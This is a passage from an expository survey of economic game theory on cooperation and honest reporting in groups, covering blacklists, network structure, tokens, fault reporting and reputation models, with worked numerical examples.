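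In the game, the bits correspond to the actions an agent has seen, and the votes to the other agents' types. One agent's conduct can noticeably affect what others see only if k grows in proportion to N. That takes about N rounds, and if (1−δ)N is large, the game will probably end long before then.

Their proof also gives a limit on cooperation in finite markets. With a million agents, δ = 0.999, G = L = 0.5 and 10% bad types, rational agents cooperate at most 38% of the time. With 1% bad types, the limit is above 100%, so it doesn't restrict cooperation at all. At this δ, the market would need about 176 million agents for the limit to fall to 10%.

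Talking helps because a message can carry many bits. But messages must carry more bits as the group grows, since the impossibility result holds for any fixed number of bits per round. Sugaya and Wolitzky find that when partners rarely meet twice, the number of possible messages must grow exponentially with N. Giving a yes-or-no verdict on each of m agents requires 2^m possible messages, so agents must have enough possible messages to describe a positive fraction of the population individually. This doesn't quite prove that they must use those messages to gossip.

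A complete list of verdicts on a million agents takes a million bits, or 125 kilobytes. A computer program can send that easily, but it is far more than an ordinary conversation can convey. If the game is long enough, agents can spread the information over several meetings. A million bits is 1,000 bits per meeting over 1,000 rounds, but 20,000 over 50 rounds.

Agents can send the bits through their actions as well as in words. Sugaya and Wolitzky cite Cramton and Schwartz's study of American spectrum auctions in the 1990s, where bidders passed information to one another in the last digits of their bids.

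### A shared blacklist

In the simplest scheme that Sugaya and Wolitzky describe, each agent keeps a blacklist and adds any partner that defects against it. Before they act, partners show each other their lists, and each adds the names on the other's list to its own. An agent then defects against partners on its list and cooperates with everyone else.

At first, the number of agents who know about a cheater nearly doubles each round, because the few who know rarely meet each other. Once most agents know, those who don't will almost certainly meet someone who does. At the average pace, the news reaches a million agents in about 24 rounds. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that the time needed for the news to spread grows only with log N, even if the cheater never passes it on.

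Before the news reaches everyone, the cheater can exploit about 20 partners and collect 1.5 from each, or about 29 in all after discounting. An agent that keeps cooperating gets about 1,000 at δ = 0.999. The table shows how many rounds the game must last on average to make cheating unprofitable when G is 0.5, assuming that there are no bad types and all reports are honest.

| Number of agents | Only the victim punishes | Everyone shares a blacklist |
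|---|---|---|
| 400 | 200 | 8 |
| 1 million | 500,000 | 18 |
| 1 billion | 500 million | 27 |

Growth therefore makes reports less effective, but very slowly. The effect matters mainly for impatient agents. At δ = 0.9, the game lasts ten rounds on average, so the blacklist deters cheating among 400 agents but not among a million. No other kind of message could spread the news much faster, because the number of agents who know can at most double each round.

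A later version of the paper lets agents talk more or less often than they trade. If a million agents traded once a day but compared lists every hour, news of a cheater could reach nearly everyone before the next day's trading.

### Where the blacklist breaks down

The blacklist is only an approximate equilibrium. An agent may gain by departing from it, but the possible gain per round shrinks towards zero as N and δ rise.

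One problem is that, as in the donation game, an agent that punishes a defector is itself treated as a defector. To avoid this, Sugaya and Wolitzky suggest blacklisting agents only for defecting against a partner that cooperated.

A more serious problem arises if an agent learns that almost everyone is a bad type. Suppose it concludes that only one other agent in a million is rational. The two will meet about once in a million rounds, so the agent should cheat when they do. At δ = 0.999 and G = 0.5, an agent gains by cheating whenever fewer than about 500 of the million agents are rational, even if news travels instantly. With 1% bad types, having so few rational agents is almost impossible, but an exact equilibrium has to allow for it.

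Telling agents to stop cooperating when they count fewer than 500 rational agents doesn't help, because cooperation can still unravel even if there are plenty of rational agents. An agent that counts 600 may fear that many others have counted 480 and will defect, so it defects too. An agent that counts 700 then has to worry about those that count 600, and so on.

### Making the truth costless

To prevent this, all rational agents in Sugaya and Wolitzky's exact equilibrium cooperate in the first round, and cooperation continues only if they learn from later messages that enough others did the same. An agent that fails to learn this can defect without being punished, because the others will later work out what it had heard and find that its defection was justified.

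Each piece of news also carries the names of everyone who passed it on. Eve might tell Frank that she heard from Dana that Gus cheated Hana in the fifth round. The group judges Gus by news that didn't pass through him, so he can't suppress it. A lone liar can't change what the group believes about other agents' matches either, because that news also arrives by other routes. If it lies about its own match, the group can also hear from its partner, who saw what happened.

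The agents form an imaginary ring. At the start of each block of rounds, each agent chooses a high or low continuation payoff for the next agent, based on how the next agent behaved in the previous block. The others help to carry this out, but their own payoffs are the same either way, so they lose nothing by reporting that behaviour truthfully. Like the witnesses in the donation game, they would be easy to bribe if the model allowed it.

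The exact equilibrium also requires extremely patient agents. With a million agents, G = L = 0.5 and a payoff margin of 0.1, the constants in the proof make a single block last at least 2.5 trillion rounds. Each pair would meet about 2.5 million times in a block and could easily enforce cooperation on its own, without reports. Sugaya and Wolitzky didn't try to make the blocks short, and they warn against reading these strategies as descriptions of real behaviour. The theorem shows that the need for honesty doesn't prevent cooperation in the limit. For networks of realistic size, the simple blacklist is a better guide, although it is only approximately an equilibrium.

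### Bad types that are selfish but not malicious

Both schemes assume that bad types are, in Sugaya and Wolitzky's words, "uncooperative and selfish, but not malevolent". A bad type can't cooperate, or would lose too much by doing so, but it gains nothing by ruining others. It still wants its partners to cooperate with it and chooses its messages accordingly.

Sugaya and Wolitzky write that their results would be harder to prove if bad types wanted to minimize everyone else's payoffs, or if the scheme had to work no matter what messages bad types sent. They don't attempt either case. They list dishonest and malicious reporting to institutions such as rating systems among the open questions.

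With the simple blacklist, agents add every name they hear and never remove one, so a single malicious agent could blacklist all one million agents, and cooperation would end about 24 rounds later. A rational agent has no reason to do this, because it would lose its own partners too. Recording who passed on each piece of news protects the group against one liar, but not against several who confirm one another's false reports.

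Honest mistakes would also fill the blacklist. If each agent accidentally defects in one round in 1,000, about half of them will have defected at least once after 700 rounds. In *Noise Tolerant Community Enforcement*, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2023) study large groups with this kind of noise and a more forgiving form of contagion. They find that more noise or a greater temptation to defect lowers payoffs faster in such a group than in a fixed partnership, so community enforcement is better suited to low-stakes dealings.

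### When one report hardly matters

Growth can also make honesty easier. McLean and Postlewaite's *Informational Size and Incentive Compatibility* (2002) studies economies in which agents know different things. It defines an agent's informational size as, roughly, how much that agent's information can change the conclusion when the group pools everything its members know. If all agents are informationally small enough, the conflict between honesty and efficiency becomes arbitrarily small.

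Suppose a seller is equally likely to be good or bad, and each witness judges the seller correctly 60% of the time. The group follows the majority of the reports. One witness is a friend of the seller and gains 5 if the group concludes that the seller is good, but he judged the seller to be bad. The group pays each witness whose report matches that of another witness picked at random. The friend expects to match 52% of the time if he is honest and 48% if he lies, so the payment for a match must be at least 25 times his expected gain from lying to keep him honest.

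| Witnesses | Chance that his report decides | Expected gain from lying | Payment needed per match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 48% | 2.40 | 60 |
| 101 | 1% | 0.05 | 1.30 |
| 301 | 0.01% | 0.0005 | 0.013 |

As in peer prediction, such payments work only if a witness's observation affects what he expects of the others.

The same idea applies to other settings. In *Informational Size and Efficient Auctions* (McLean and Postlewaite, 2002), each bidder may know something that affects the object's value to the others, such as how much oil lies under a tract of land. The payments needed for an efficient outcome become arbitrarily small as the bidders' informational size shrinks. In *Robustness of public equilibria in repeated games with private monitoring*, McLean, Obara and Postlewaite (2014) ask when agents who each see something different can pool their signals and behave almost as if they had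 all seen the same thing, and give a condition under which strict equilibria of the game with public signals survive.

McLean and Postlewaite's original result assumes that the agents' combined information resolves nearly all uncertainty. They relax this assumption in *Informational Size and Incentive Compatibility without Negligible Aggregate Uncertainty*.

Adding agents to a network doesn't necessarily make each of them informationally small. In Sugaya and Wolitzky's model, only two agents see each match, whether the group has 400 members or a million. A victim's report about that match matters just as much in the larger group. Growth makes honest reporting easier only if it adds witnesses to the same fact, as when thousands of buyers rate one seller.

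Even then, witnesses may not bother to report. Suppose a witness has no friendship with the seller and values a correct verdict at 5. His report matters only if the others are tied, in which case it makes the verdict correct 60% of the time instead of the 50% expected from a coin toss. Reporting is therefore worth 0.24 to him with three witnesses, but only 0.00005 with 301, because ties are much rarer. If observing the seller and writing a report takes effort equivalent to a loss of 0.01, he will do it in the small group but not in the large one.

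The group can pay a witness for his effort, but the payment needed doesn't fall as the group grows. A witness who reports at random matches another 50% of the time, compared with 52% for an honest one. The payment per match must therefore be at least 0.50 to cover an effort cost of 0.01, which is nearly 40 times the payment needed to prevent lying among 301 witnesses. The group could save money by asking fewer witnesses, but each report would then matter more and lying would become more tempting.

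Agents with little influence are also harder to deter if the group responds only to overall results. Sugaya and Wolitzky describe work following Green (1980) and Sabourian (1990) on large games in which a single agent's action hardly affects what others observe. In these games, if δ stays fixed while N grows, every equilibrium approaches an equilibrium of the game played once. For instance, if buyers respond only to the average rating of all sellers in a market, a seller loses almost nothing by cheating. Ratings of individual sellers avoid this problem because each seller strongly affects its own rating, even though each buyer affects it only slightly.

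### Why honesty limits cooperation in some models and not in others

Sugaya and Wolitzky find that the need for honest reports doesn't ultimately limit cooperation. In Ali and Miller's model, however, a victim may hide that it was cheated. These results are consistent because the models make different assumptions about patience and how much agents can gain by cheating.

In Sugaya and Wolitzky's model, G stays fixed as δ approaches 1. A cheater never gains more than 1.5 from one partner in a round, but its future payoffs become worth more and more. The group can therefore set aside long periods for talk and design later rewards and punishments so that reporters lose nothing by being honest.

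Ali and Miller keep the discount rate r fixed and let partners choose their effort, which they raise until cheating is as attractive as cooperating. When r is 0.1, two partners on their own can sustain an effort of 10, and cheating and cooperating are each worth 110. If r falls to 0.01, they can sustain an effort of 100, and each choice is worth 10,100. The partners are more patient, but they also trust each other with more, so honesty is as hard to sustain as before.

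Suppose instead that nobody can make an effort above 13.2. When r was 0.1, Bob got 110 by telling Carol about Ann and 188 by hiding what Ann had done and cheating Carol. When r is 0.01, he gets over 1,300 by telling Carol, because the two of them can now sustain an effort of 13.2 on their own. Cheating her still gets him only 188, so he tells the truth.

The models also differ in which punishments they allow. Ali and Miller's negative result covers only permanent ostracism, while Sugaya and Wolitzky let agents use any strategy, including ones too complicated for a real group to follow.

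A marketplace for many small, similar orders is closer to Sugaya and Wolitzky's model. A network of lenders is closer to Ali and Miller's if each borrower can borrow as much as others trust it to repay. In such a network, agents who become more patient may make larger loans, and victims may be no more willing to report a default than before.

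## How does the pattern of connections matter?

In a market with random matching, any two agents may meet and exchange news. In many groups, though, agents deal with only a few fixed partners, and news has to pass from neighbour to neighbour. An agent who stands between two others can then control what they learn about its own conduct.

### A line and a ring

*Communication with tokens in repeated games on networks* (Wolitzky, 2015) begins with three agents on a line, here called Lena, Max and Nina. Lena and Nina each deal only with Max, who is in the middle. In both relationships, the partners play a prisoner's dilemma every round and earn 1 each if they cooperate. Suppose δ is 0.9, so that each relationship is worth 9 to each partner in future payoffs, and that Max can gain 12 by cheating Lena and 4 by cheating Nina.

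If everyone sees everything, both women can stop cooperating with Max after he cheats either of them. He would lose 18, which is more than the 16 he could gain by cheating both at once. But if each sees only her own dealings with him, he can cheat Lena, gaining 12 and losing 9, and carry on with Nina as before.

Talking doesn't help, because Lena can reach Nina only through Max. After cheating Lena, he can still tell Nina whatever he would have told her if he had been honest. Nina sees and hears the same things in both cases, so she can't react to the cheating.

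If Lena and Nina can also talk to each other, the line becomes a ring. Max can still tell Nina that all is well, but Lena will tell her otherwise. Nina doesn't know which of them is lying, but in Wolitzky's construction she doesn't need to, because conflicting reports make all three agents stop cooperating with everyone. Max would lose 18, so he doesn't cheat. Lena doesn't accuse him falsely either, because she would lose the 9 that her relationship with him is worth.

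The new link lets the news travel without going through Max, but Lena also needs a reason to pass it on. If she also trades with Nina, raising the alarm ends that relationship too. She is willing to raise it because she and Max each expect the other to do so anyway, as with Ann and Bob.

A milder response gives victims a better reason to talk. Nava describes a 2011 model by Lippert and Spagnolo in which innocent agents keep cooperating while they pass on news of the cheating, until it reaches a neighbour of the cheater who benefits from punishing him. Rings have a further advantage in this model. Suppose favours flow in one direction, so that Lena helps Max, Max helps Nina, and nobody helps Lena. Lena then loses nothing if she stops helping Max. If Nina helps Lena, the three form a ring, and Nina can withdraw her help once she hears from Max, which also saves her effort.

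### Networks without a gatekeeper

A network is 2-connected if it stays connected when any single agent is removed. Every pair of agents then has at least two paths between them that share no intermediate agent. Wolitzky proves that in such a network, cheap talk between neighbours can sustain any payoffs that the agents could reach if all information were public. If the network is not 2-connected, there are games in which cheap talk cannot sustain all of those payoffs.

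A ring of 400 agents is 2-connected and has only one more link than a line of 400. But a network where every agent has at least two links may not be 2-connected. Suppose Max belongs to two triangles, one with Lena and Lars and the other with Nina and Noah. Everyone has at least two neighbours, but all news between the triangles goes through Max. Each linked pair also has a neighbour in common, a pattern that Nava reports from a study of favour exchange in rural India by Jackson, Rodriguez-Barraquer and Tan. Common neighbours can spread news locally without making the whole network 2-connected.

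The theorem assumes that everyone knows the network, that both partners in a relationship see the same outcome, and that agents can exchange as many messages as they like between rounds, so the speed at which news spreads doesn't matter. Mutual defection must also be the worst that partners can do to each other, so that agents can punish without working out who is guilty.

Sometimes a gatekeeper does no harm. If δ is above about 0.923, Max values his future with Lena at more than 12 and won't cheat her even if Nina never finds out. If δ is below about 0.889, he will cheat both women even if information is public. With these payoffs, a second path matters only in the narrow range between these two values. The range would be wider if Max had more relationships to lose.

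### Paying with tokens

If agents can't add a link, they can use tokens, objects of no value in themselves that they can hand over but not copy. In Wolitzky's simplest scheme, Lena gives Max a token whenever he cooperates with her, and Nina cooperates with him only if he first gives her a token. If he cheats Lena, he has no token to give Nina, so he loses her cooperation too, whatever he tells her.

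Tokens are therefore a simple form of evidence, which Max can withhold but not invent. A dated receipt with Lena's signature would also work. But either one gives Lena some leverage over Max, because she can threaten not to give it to him even if he has earned it.

Wolitzky proves that with both tokens and talk, agents in any connected network can do as well as they could with public information. The general scheme has to convey more than whether Max cooperated, so it numbers every possible outcome of a round. Suppose Lena believes that the outcome was number 5. She sends five tokens through Max to Nina. Nina checks them against what Max told her, adds five more and sends them all back, so Lena expects to receive ten.

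If Max told Nina that the outcome was number 8, he is three tokens short. If he told her it was number 3, he can pass on three tokens and keep two. Nina then returns six, so he has at most eight to give Lena, and Lena knows that something is wrong. When the numbers match, Lena confirms the match by sending a larger payment to Nina and back.

The scheme requires tokens that agents can divide without limit. In the simplest version, Lena would run out if she paid a whole token every round, but two tokens would last forever if she halved the payment each time. With a fixed supply of whole tokens, Nina's stock must eventually reach a peak. From then on, Max no longer needs new tokens from Lena to satisfy Nina, so he can cheat Lena safely. Giving Lena and Nina new tokens every round would solve this.

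The scheme can also fail if Max can keep secrets from Nina. If she doesn't know how many tokens he started with, he can pay her from a hidden stock. If she isn't sure that he deals with Lena, he can claim that he doesn't and so has no tokens to show.

### Finding out who did it

Wolitzky's agents punish everyone when reports conflict. To punish only the culprit, they have to identify him. Tomala (2011), in *Fault Reporting in Partially Known Networks and Folk Theorems*, studies agents who see everything their neighbours do but know nothing about the network beyond them. There is a protocol, a set of rules for sending messages, that lets all of them learn who misbehaved if and only if the network is 2-connected.

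The requirement is weaker if agents can share authentication keys, secret codes that let a receiver check who wrote a message and whether anyone has altered it. The network then only has to stay connected after losing any single link, as the two triangles do.

Suppose Max, at the centre of the triangles, falsely accuses Lena. Without keys, he can tell Nina that Lars confirmed the accusation. Keys prevent him from forging messages from Lena and Lars, but he can still block them. If Nina hears from neither and knows that at most one agent has broken the rules, she can conclude that it was Max. If Lena were Max's only neighbour on that side, Nina couldn't tell whether he had blocked Lena's message or Lena had stayed silent to hide her guilt.

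Earlier results of this kind did not require agents to be willing to carry out the punishments. *Local Communication in Repeated Games with Local Monitoring* (Laclau 2012) adds this requirement for groups of four. One application is a team that shares its profits, in which each member sees only the effort of direct colleagues. When a member's colleagues report him, the team punishes him by cutting his share. This raises everyone else's share, which gives the others a reason to accuse him falsely. If members can talk only to direct colleagues, a folk theorem holds for every 2-connected network of four, which means a ring, a ring with one diagonal, or a group in which everyone is linked.

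### A folk theorem for any number of agents

*A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games* (Benso, 2025) extends the result to groups of any size. Agents see only their neighbours' actions and can send messages only to neighbours. An agent can choose which neighbours to address, but must send them all the same message. The folk theorem holds if the network is 2-connected and the possible payoffs vary enough for the group to reward and punish agents separately.

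The protocol relies on random numbers. Suppose Lena, Max, Nina and Omar form a ring in that order, so that Lena's neighbours are Max and Omar. Max falsely announces to his neighbours that Lena cheated, and attaches a random number, 0.3718. Lena hears this, tells Omar that Max lied and gives him the number, and Omar passes both on to Nina. Nina sees that the number matches the one she received from Max, so she knows that the denial comes from someone who heard him, and she ignores his accusation. Omar could not have made up the denial, because he isn't Max's neighbour and would have had to guess the number.

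This works only if the accused hears the accusation. If Max could whisper to Nina while appearing to address both neighbours, Lena wouldn't know what to deny. A real cheater also hears the number and may try to discredit a true accusation, but her denial has to go through Omar, who also saw her cheat and can block it.

Agents repeat each accusation over a block of rounds so that occasional lies can't stop it. *Robust communication on networks* (2020) also relies on repetition to get a message to a distant receiver. It proves that in a ring of n agents, stopping the message in both directions takes at least 2n − 2 breaches of the rules. A block lasts 2n − 3 rounds, and at most one agent breaks the rules in each, so the message gets through in at least one direction.

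Once everyone knows who cheated, Benso's agents punish the cheater for a limited time and then reward those who took part. Before punishment can start, the protocol allows 6 rounds for the news to spread if the longest ring in the network has four agents, 120 rounds if it has ten, and 316,410 if it has 400. The folk theorem still holds because it lets δ be as close to 1 as necessary, but at δ = 0.999 the game lasts only 1,000 rounds on average.

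Benso assumes that at most one agent deviates in any round and that the others believe this. He conjectures that a group facing k deviators per round would need k separate rings through every pair of agents, and leaves coalitions for future work. Two paths offer no protection if the same hidden owner controls an agent on each path.

### When the listener has other sources

Galeotti, Ghiglino and Squintani, and later Pin, study neighbours who talk and act only once, so their results are not about repeated games. With no later punishment to fear, an agent is honest only if the immediate effect of lying would be bad for it.

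*Strategic Information Transmission in Networks* (Galeotti, Ghiglino and Squintani, 2009) finds that an agent is less willing to be truthful to a neighbour when more others inform that neighbour. Suppose Nina is deciding what share of her orders to give to a seller, and wants it to equal the seller's chance of delivering intact goods. At first, she considers every chance from 0 to 1 equally likely. Nina and her neighbours have each seen one delivery. Her neighbour Omar saw goods arrive broken, but he would like the seller's share to be 0.1 higher than Nina would. Nina and Omar each lose the square of the difference between the share she chooses and their own ideal share.

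If k neighbours, including Omar, report truthfully, changing one report moves Nina's choice by 1/(k+3). The table shows what Omar would gain by claiming that his delivery was intact.

| Truthful neighbours (k) | Effect of his lie on her choice | His gain from lying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | −0.013 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| 20 | 0.04 | 0.007 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.002 |

If Omar is Nina's only informant, a lie would push her well past the share he wants, so he tells the truth. If she has seven informants, a lie would move her exactly as far as he wants, so he lies. In general, he is honest only if their ideals differ by at most 1/(2(k+3)), where k is the number of informants she has.

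This is consistent with McLean and Postlewaite's finding that honesty costs less to secure when each agent matters less. Without payments, Omar lies however small his gain is. Beyond seven informants that gain shrinks, so a small payment would be enough to keep him honest in a large crowd.

Galeotti and colleagues apply the result to two communities that want different things. As the communities grow, truthful communication between them decreases. Members of the larger community may still be honest with the smaller one even when members of the smaller one are not honest with them, because people in a large community already have many honest informants.

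### Closed clubs

Agents with the same goal may still mislead each other if they have different information. *Truthful Communication and Exclusive Information Clubs* (Pin, 2026) studies agents who each receive a noisy signal about an unknown quantity and choose an action. Each agent wants its action to be close to both the true value and its neighbours' actions.

On a line of three, the agent in the middle hears both ends, so she gives each end's signal less weight than the agent at that end does. An agent at the end wants her action to be closer to his own, so he exaggerates. In Pin's example, he reports 5/4 of his signal, so a signal of 2 becomes 2.5. This reduces his expected loss by only about 1%, but that is enough to rule out truthful communication. The middle agent could not solve the problem by discounting his reports, because he would then inflate them by another quarter.

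Linking the two ends of the line to form a triangle makes honesty an equilibrium again, but for a different reason than in Wolitzky's model. All three agents now receive the same signals and choose the same action, so a lie would only make their actions differ. Pin proves that honesty is an equilibrium in any clique, a group whose members are all linked to each other and to nobody else. The proof doesn't cover a ring of four, which has no gatekeeper but isn't a clique.

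When links carry a penalty, agents sort themselves into such cliques by the quality of their information. Suppose two experts have signals four times as precise as those of two novices, and a novice's signal is as precise as what everyone knew beforehand. If the penalty is 0.05 for each side of a link, the experts pair up and their expected squared error is 0.11. Adding a novice would reduce it by only 0.01, so they keep the novices out. The novices pair up too, with an error of 0.33. If each expert had paired with a novice instead, everyone's error would have been 0.17, below the average of 0.22 in the sorted pairs, with the same number of links.

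Closed groups can also do well in repeated games. Nava describes a 2013 model by Ali and Miller in which agents enforce cooperation by contagion, and cliques are the best networks when agents don't vary their behaviour over time. But the members of a clique without outside links cannot warn outsiders about a member they have expelled.

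## Can an agent's own reputation for honesty keep it truthful?

A group can sometimes check a report without a second witness, because the facts may come out later. If an adviser recommends a seller who then fails to deliver, the buyer can see that the advice was wrong and ignore the adviser next time. This gives an adviser who wants people to keep listening to him a reason to be honest.

### Building credibility in order to spend it

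Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, studies how long reputation gives an adviser a reason to be honest. As Valsecchi (2018) describes the model in *Learning from Experts*, the adviser is either a friend or an enemy of the listener, who doesn't know which but learns after every round whether the advice was accurate. An enemy has to be accurate for a while to become credible, and at some point he gains more by using that credibility to deceive the listener.

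Suppose a buyer splits a budget between two sellers, North and South. Only one will deliver, and each is equally likely to. An adviser knows which one will and recommends a seller to the buyer. With probability 0.8 he is a friend, who always tells the truth. Otherwise he is an enemy, who gains whatever the buyer gives to the wrong seller. The buyer gives the recommended seller a share of the budget equal to the chance that the advice is true. They do this twice, with a budget of 100 in the first round and B in the second.

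In the second round an enemy has no reputation left to protect, so he lies. If the buyer caught him lying in the first round, she ignores him and splits B evenly, and he gets 0.5B. If his first report was true, she trusts him with a share of 0.8/p, where p is the chance she gave to that first report being true. His total payoff is therefore

100p + 0.5B if he lies first, and

100(1−p) + (0.8/p)B if he tells the truth first.

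| Second budget | Chance that an enemy tells the truth first | Chance that he is a friend, after a true report |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0% | 100% |
| 200 | 47% | 89% |
| 400 | 100% | 80% |

If the two budgets are equal, an enemy lies in the first report, so a true first report proves that the adviser is a friend. If the second budget is 400, every enemy tells the truth in the first report. The buyer then gets good advice on the small decision but learns nothing about whether the adviser is a friend, and an enemy costs her 320 on the large decision. An adviser's perfect record on small decisions is therefore weak evidence of honesty on a much larger one.

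These enemies gain from being trusted only when they betray that trust. An adviser who also earned a fee for each consultation might stay honest indefinitely, like Dixit's intermediary.

Bénabou and Laroque (1992) studied advisers whose own information is sometimes wrong, so a false report may be an honest mistake. If the information is right 90% of the time and enemies always lie, a false report lowers the chance that the adviser is a friend from 80% to 31%. An enemy can then blame bad luck and rebuild his credibility with a few true reports.

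### Lying to look unbiased

Both models assume that a friend tells the truth. In *Political Correctness*, Morris (2001) lets the friend choose, and finds that she may lie so that people will believe her later.

In his model, a good adviser wants the same decision as the listener, and a bad one always pushes in one direction. Suppose a buyer asks whether a seller is reliable, but worries that the adviser takes commissions from the seller. The seller is equally likely to be reliable or not, and the adviser's information is right 90% of the time. The buyer starts out 80% sure that the adviser is good. If good advisers are honest and bad ones always praise the seller, the buyer's confidence that the adviser is good changes as follows.

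| Report | What the seller turns out to be | Chance that the adviser is good |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable | Either | 100% |
| Reliable | Reliable | 78% |
| Reliable | Unreliable | 29% |

Praise lowers the adviser's reputation even when it is correct. A good adviser who thinks the seller is reliable may therefore warn the buyer against him, so that the buyer will trust her next time. With these numbers and Morris's payoffs, the lie is worthwhile if the later decision matters about 42 times as much as the current one. If the buyer starts out only 50% sure of her, 14 times is enough. Such a ratio is plausible if the current question is minor or if she expects to give advice for years.

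If good advisers avoid praising the seller so as not to look biased, praise becomes a stronger sign of bias, and bad advisers have more reason to avoid it too. The lie then does less to distinguish good advisers from bad ones. Morris proves that if a good adviser cares enough about her reputation, the only equilibrium is babbling, in which advice carries no information. His example is a social scientist who has concluded that affirmative action is a poor remedy for racism but recommends it so that nobody will think she is racist.

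Concern for reputation also restrains bad advisers and can help the listener tell them from good ones. Morris finds that any of these effects can outweigh the others. The danger is greatest for witnesses whose motives are already in doubt. For example, a rival who saw a seller cheat may say nothing, because others would attribute the accusation to rivalry and discount what he says later.

### Shading reports towards what people expect

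An unbiased expert may still want to seem well informed. In *Reputational cheap talk*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) study an expert whose audience judges her ability by comparing her report with the facts. Reporting exactly what she saw may not be her best strategy.

In the simplest version there are two possible states, and an expert of ability t receives the correct signal with probability (1+t)/2. She doesn't know her own t. If her expected ability is E, honest reporting is an equilibrium only when the prior probability of each state lies between

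(1−E)/2 and (1+E)/2.

At E = 0.6 the expert is right 80% of the time, and the range is 0.2 to 0.8. Suppose an inspector this accurate has to say whether a seller cheated, and only 10% of sellers cheat. If she sees signs of cheating, the chance that he cheated is still only 31%, because cheating is rare. She reports that he was honest because that report will probably turn out to be right.

Paying witnesses for agreeing with each other had the same effect, but here the group eventually learns the truth. Comparing reports with the facts is therefore not enough to make experts honest about rare events, such as cheating in a cooperative group. A group that could commit to a proper scoring rule could avoid the problem by asking the inspector for a probability and rewarding her for answering 31%. But her reputation is whatever the audience concludes about her ability, not a payment rule that somebody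 chose.

Ottaviani and Sørensen find that when signals can take many values, complete honesty is impossible except in special cases. Valsecchi describes a version in which experts send at most two different messages, so they can convey the direction of their information but not its strength. Competition can reverse this distortion. Valsecchi also covers a forecasting contest in which the most accurate forecasters share a prize. Contestants exaggerate what they know because fewer rivals will be right if the outcome is unusual.

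### A reputation for keeping one's word

An agent can also report what it intends to do. *A Reputation for Honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2020) studies a patient firm that announces its intended action to a new customer each round. Later customers can see whether it kept its word. The firm may be an honest type, which chooses its announcements strategically but always does what it announces, or an opportunistic type, which can announce one thing and do another.

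In one example, a firm's costs vary from day to day. If the customer trusts it, high quality earns the firm 1 on a good day and −1 on a bad day. Low quality earns it 2 if the customer trusts it and 0 otherwise. Suppose 80% of days are good. A firm with a reputation for always supplying high quality averages 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A firm that customers trust to keep its word can announce high quality on good days and low quality on bad ones, without customers needing to know its costs. It averages 0.8, because it earns 1 on good days and 0 on bad ones.

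But customers' beliefs may prevent the firm from building this reputation. Suppose they think only an opportunistic firm would promise high quality. An honest firm would lose customers' trust by making that promise, so it announces low quality every day and delivers it. It earns nothing, and customers never find out they were wrong because it never promises high quality. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that such equilibria exist no matter how patient the firm is, provided it can always choose either quality.

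Equilibria in which customers treat a promise of high quality as proof of dishonesty disappear if customers think the firm sometimes can't choose its quality. A contractor may be too ill to do good work, or an inspection may force a firm to supply high quality. An honest firm must then sometimes promise high quality, so the promise can't prove dishonesty. If only high quality is available on 1% of days and only low quality on another 1%, a sufficiently patient firm of either type earns an average payoff of at least 0.778 in every equilibrium.

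The proof limits how many rounds customers can go on doubting a firm that keeps its word. Suppose they start out thinking there is a 1% chance that the firm is honest. Each time they see at least a 5% chance that the firm will break its word, and it doesn't, their estimate of that 1% chance rises by a factor of at least 1/0.95. This can happen at most 89 times, because a 90th would push the estimate above 100%.

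A similar result holds when a firm reports the quality of something it has already made. If every quality is possible at every level of effort, a patient firm can secure the payoff from its best commitment. If effort determines quality exactly, there is again an equilibrium in which the firm earns nothing. Some randomness in outcomes helps honest agents in this model because they then have to make the claims that others distrust.

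### Limiting how often an agent can make a claim

Others may never learn whether an agent's report was true, for instance when it reports how badly it needs help. Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, showed that a group can still check whether an agent's reports have the right frequencies over many rounds.

Suppose an agent's need is high or low with equal probability in each of 100 rounds, and it gets help only if it reports a high need. Help is worth 5 to it when its need is high and 1 when its need is low. Without a limit, it would report a high need every time. If it can make only 50 such reports, a false one gains it 1 now but may lose it help worth 5 later, so it does better to save them for rounds when its need is high.

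An agent that must report high need in exactly 50 of 100 rounds can't be completely honest, because its need will rarely be high in exactly 50. The number of rounds with high need differs from 50 by four on average, so about 4% of its reports will be false even if it is as honest as the budget allows. With 10,000 rounds and a budget of 5,000 high reports, this falls to 0.4%. Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that as the number of decisions linked by such a budget grows, agents can get payoffs arbitrarily close to those they would have if everyone were honest.

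The result requires an efficient rule, such as one that gives help where it is worth most. If the group wanted to help agents when their need was low, an agent could swap the two labels and stay within its budget. The group also has to know how often each agent's need is truly high. Suppose the budget allows 50 reports of high need. An agent whose need is high in 70 rounds has to hide it in 20 of them, while one whose need is high in only 30 can make 20 false claims.

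Escobar and Toikka (2013), in *Efficiency in Games with Markovian Private Information*, extend the idea to repeated games in which an agent's situation in one round affects the next. Counting reports is not enough in these games. If an agent's needs stay the same from one round to the next 90% of the time, honest reports should switch between high and low about 10 times in 100 rounds. An agent that alternates every round makes the right number of each report but switches 99 times, so they also test the order of the reports. They show that, in general, sufficiently patient players can come arbitrarily close to any efficient payoffs above a certain minimum without paying each other, provided that their situations change independently and everyone can see their actions.

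Those equilibria are only approximately honest. Hörner, Takahashi and Vieille (2015), in *Truthful Equilibria in Dynamic Bayesian Games*, look for equilibria in which players report truthfully in every round. They characterize a set of payoffs that very patient players can reach in such equilibria, by treating changes in continuation payoffs like money in a game played once. If each player's information is independent of the others' and concerns only its own payoffs, requiring honest reports restricts the payoffs players can reach only because they could punish one another more harshly if they were allowed to withhold information during punishments.

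A budget works well for claims about an agent's own needs, because the agent wants to make them when they are true. It is less useful for accusations, because a witness who can denounce only five sellers a year may still choose five honest ones who compete with his brother.

### Customers with a reputation for complaining

The target of a report often knows whether the report is true, even if the public doesn't. Jurca and Faltings (2011), in *Obtaining Reliable Feedback for Sanctioning Reputation Mechanisms*, use this knowledge to limit how many false reports a rating system can contain when customers return to the same seller.

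In one example, a client regularly orders pizza from the same shop. A pizza costs 1 and is worth 2 to her if it arrives on time, but nothing if it is late. She could instead go to a restaurant that always serves it hot for 1.2. Prompt delivery costs the shop 0.8 and succeeds 99% of the time. If the pizza is late, the shop can refund her. If the shop doesn't, she can complain. A complaint harms the shop's rating, but she also pays a fine of 0.01 because the rating system can't detect which of them is lying.

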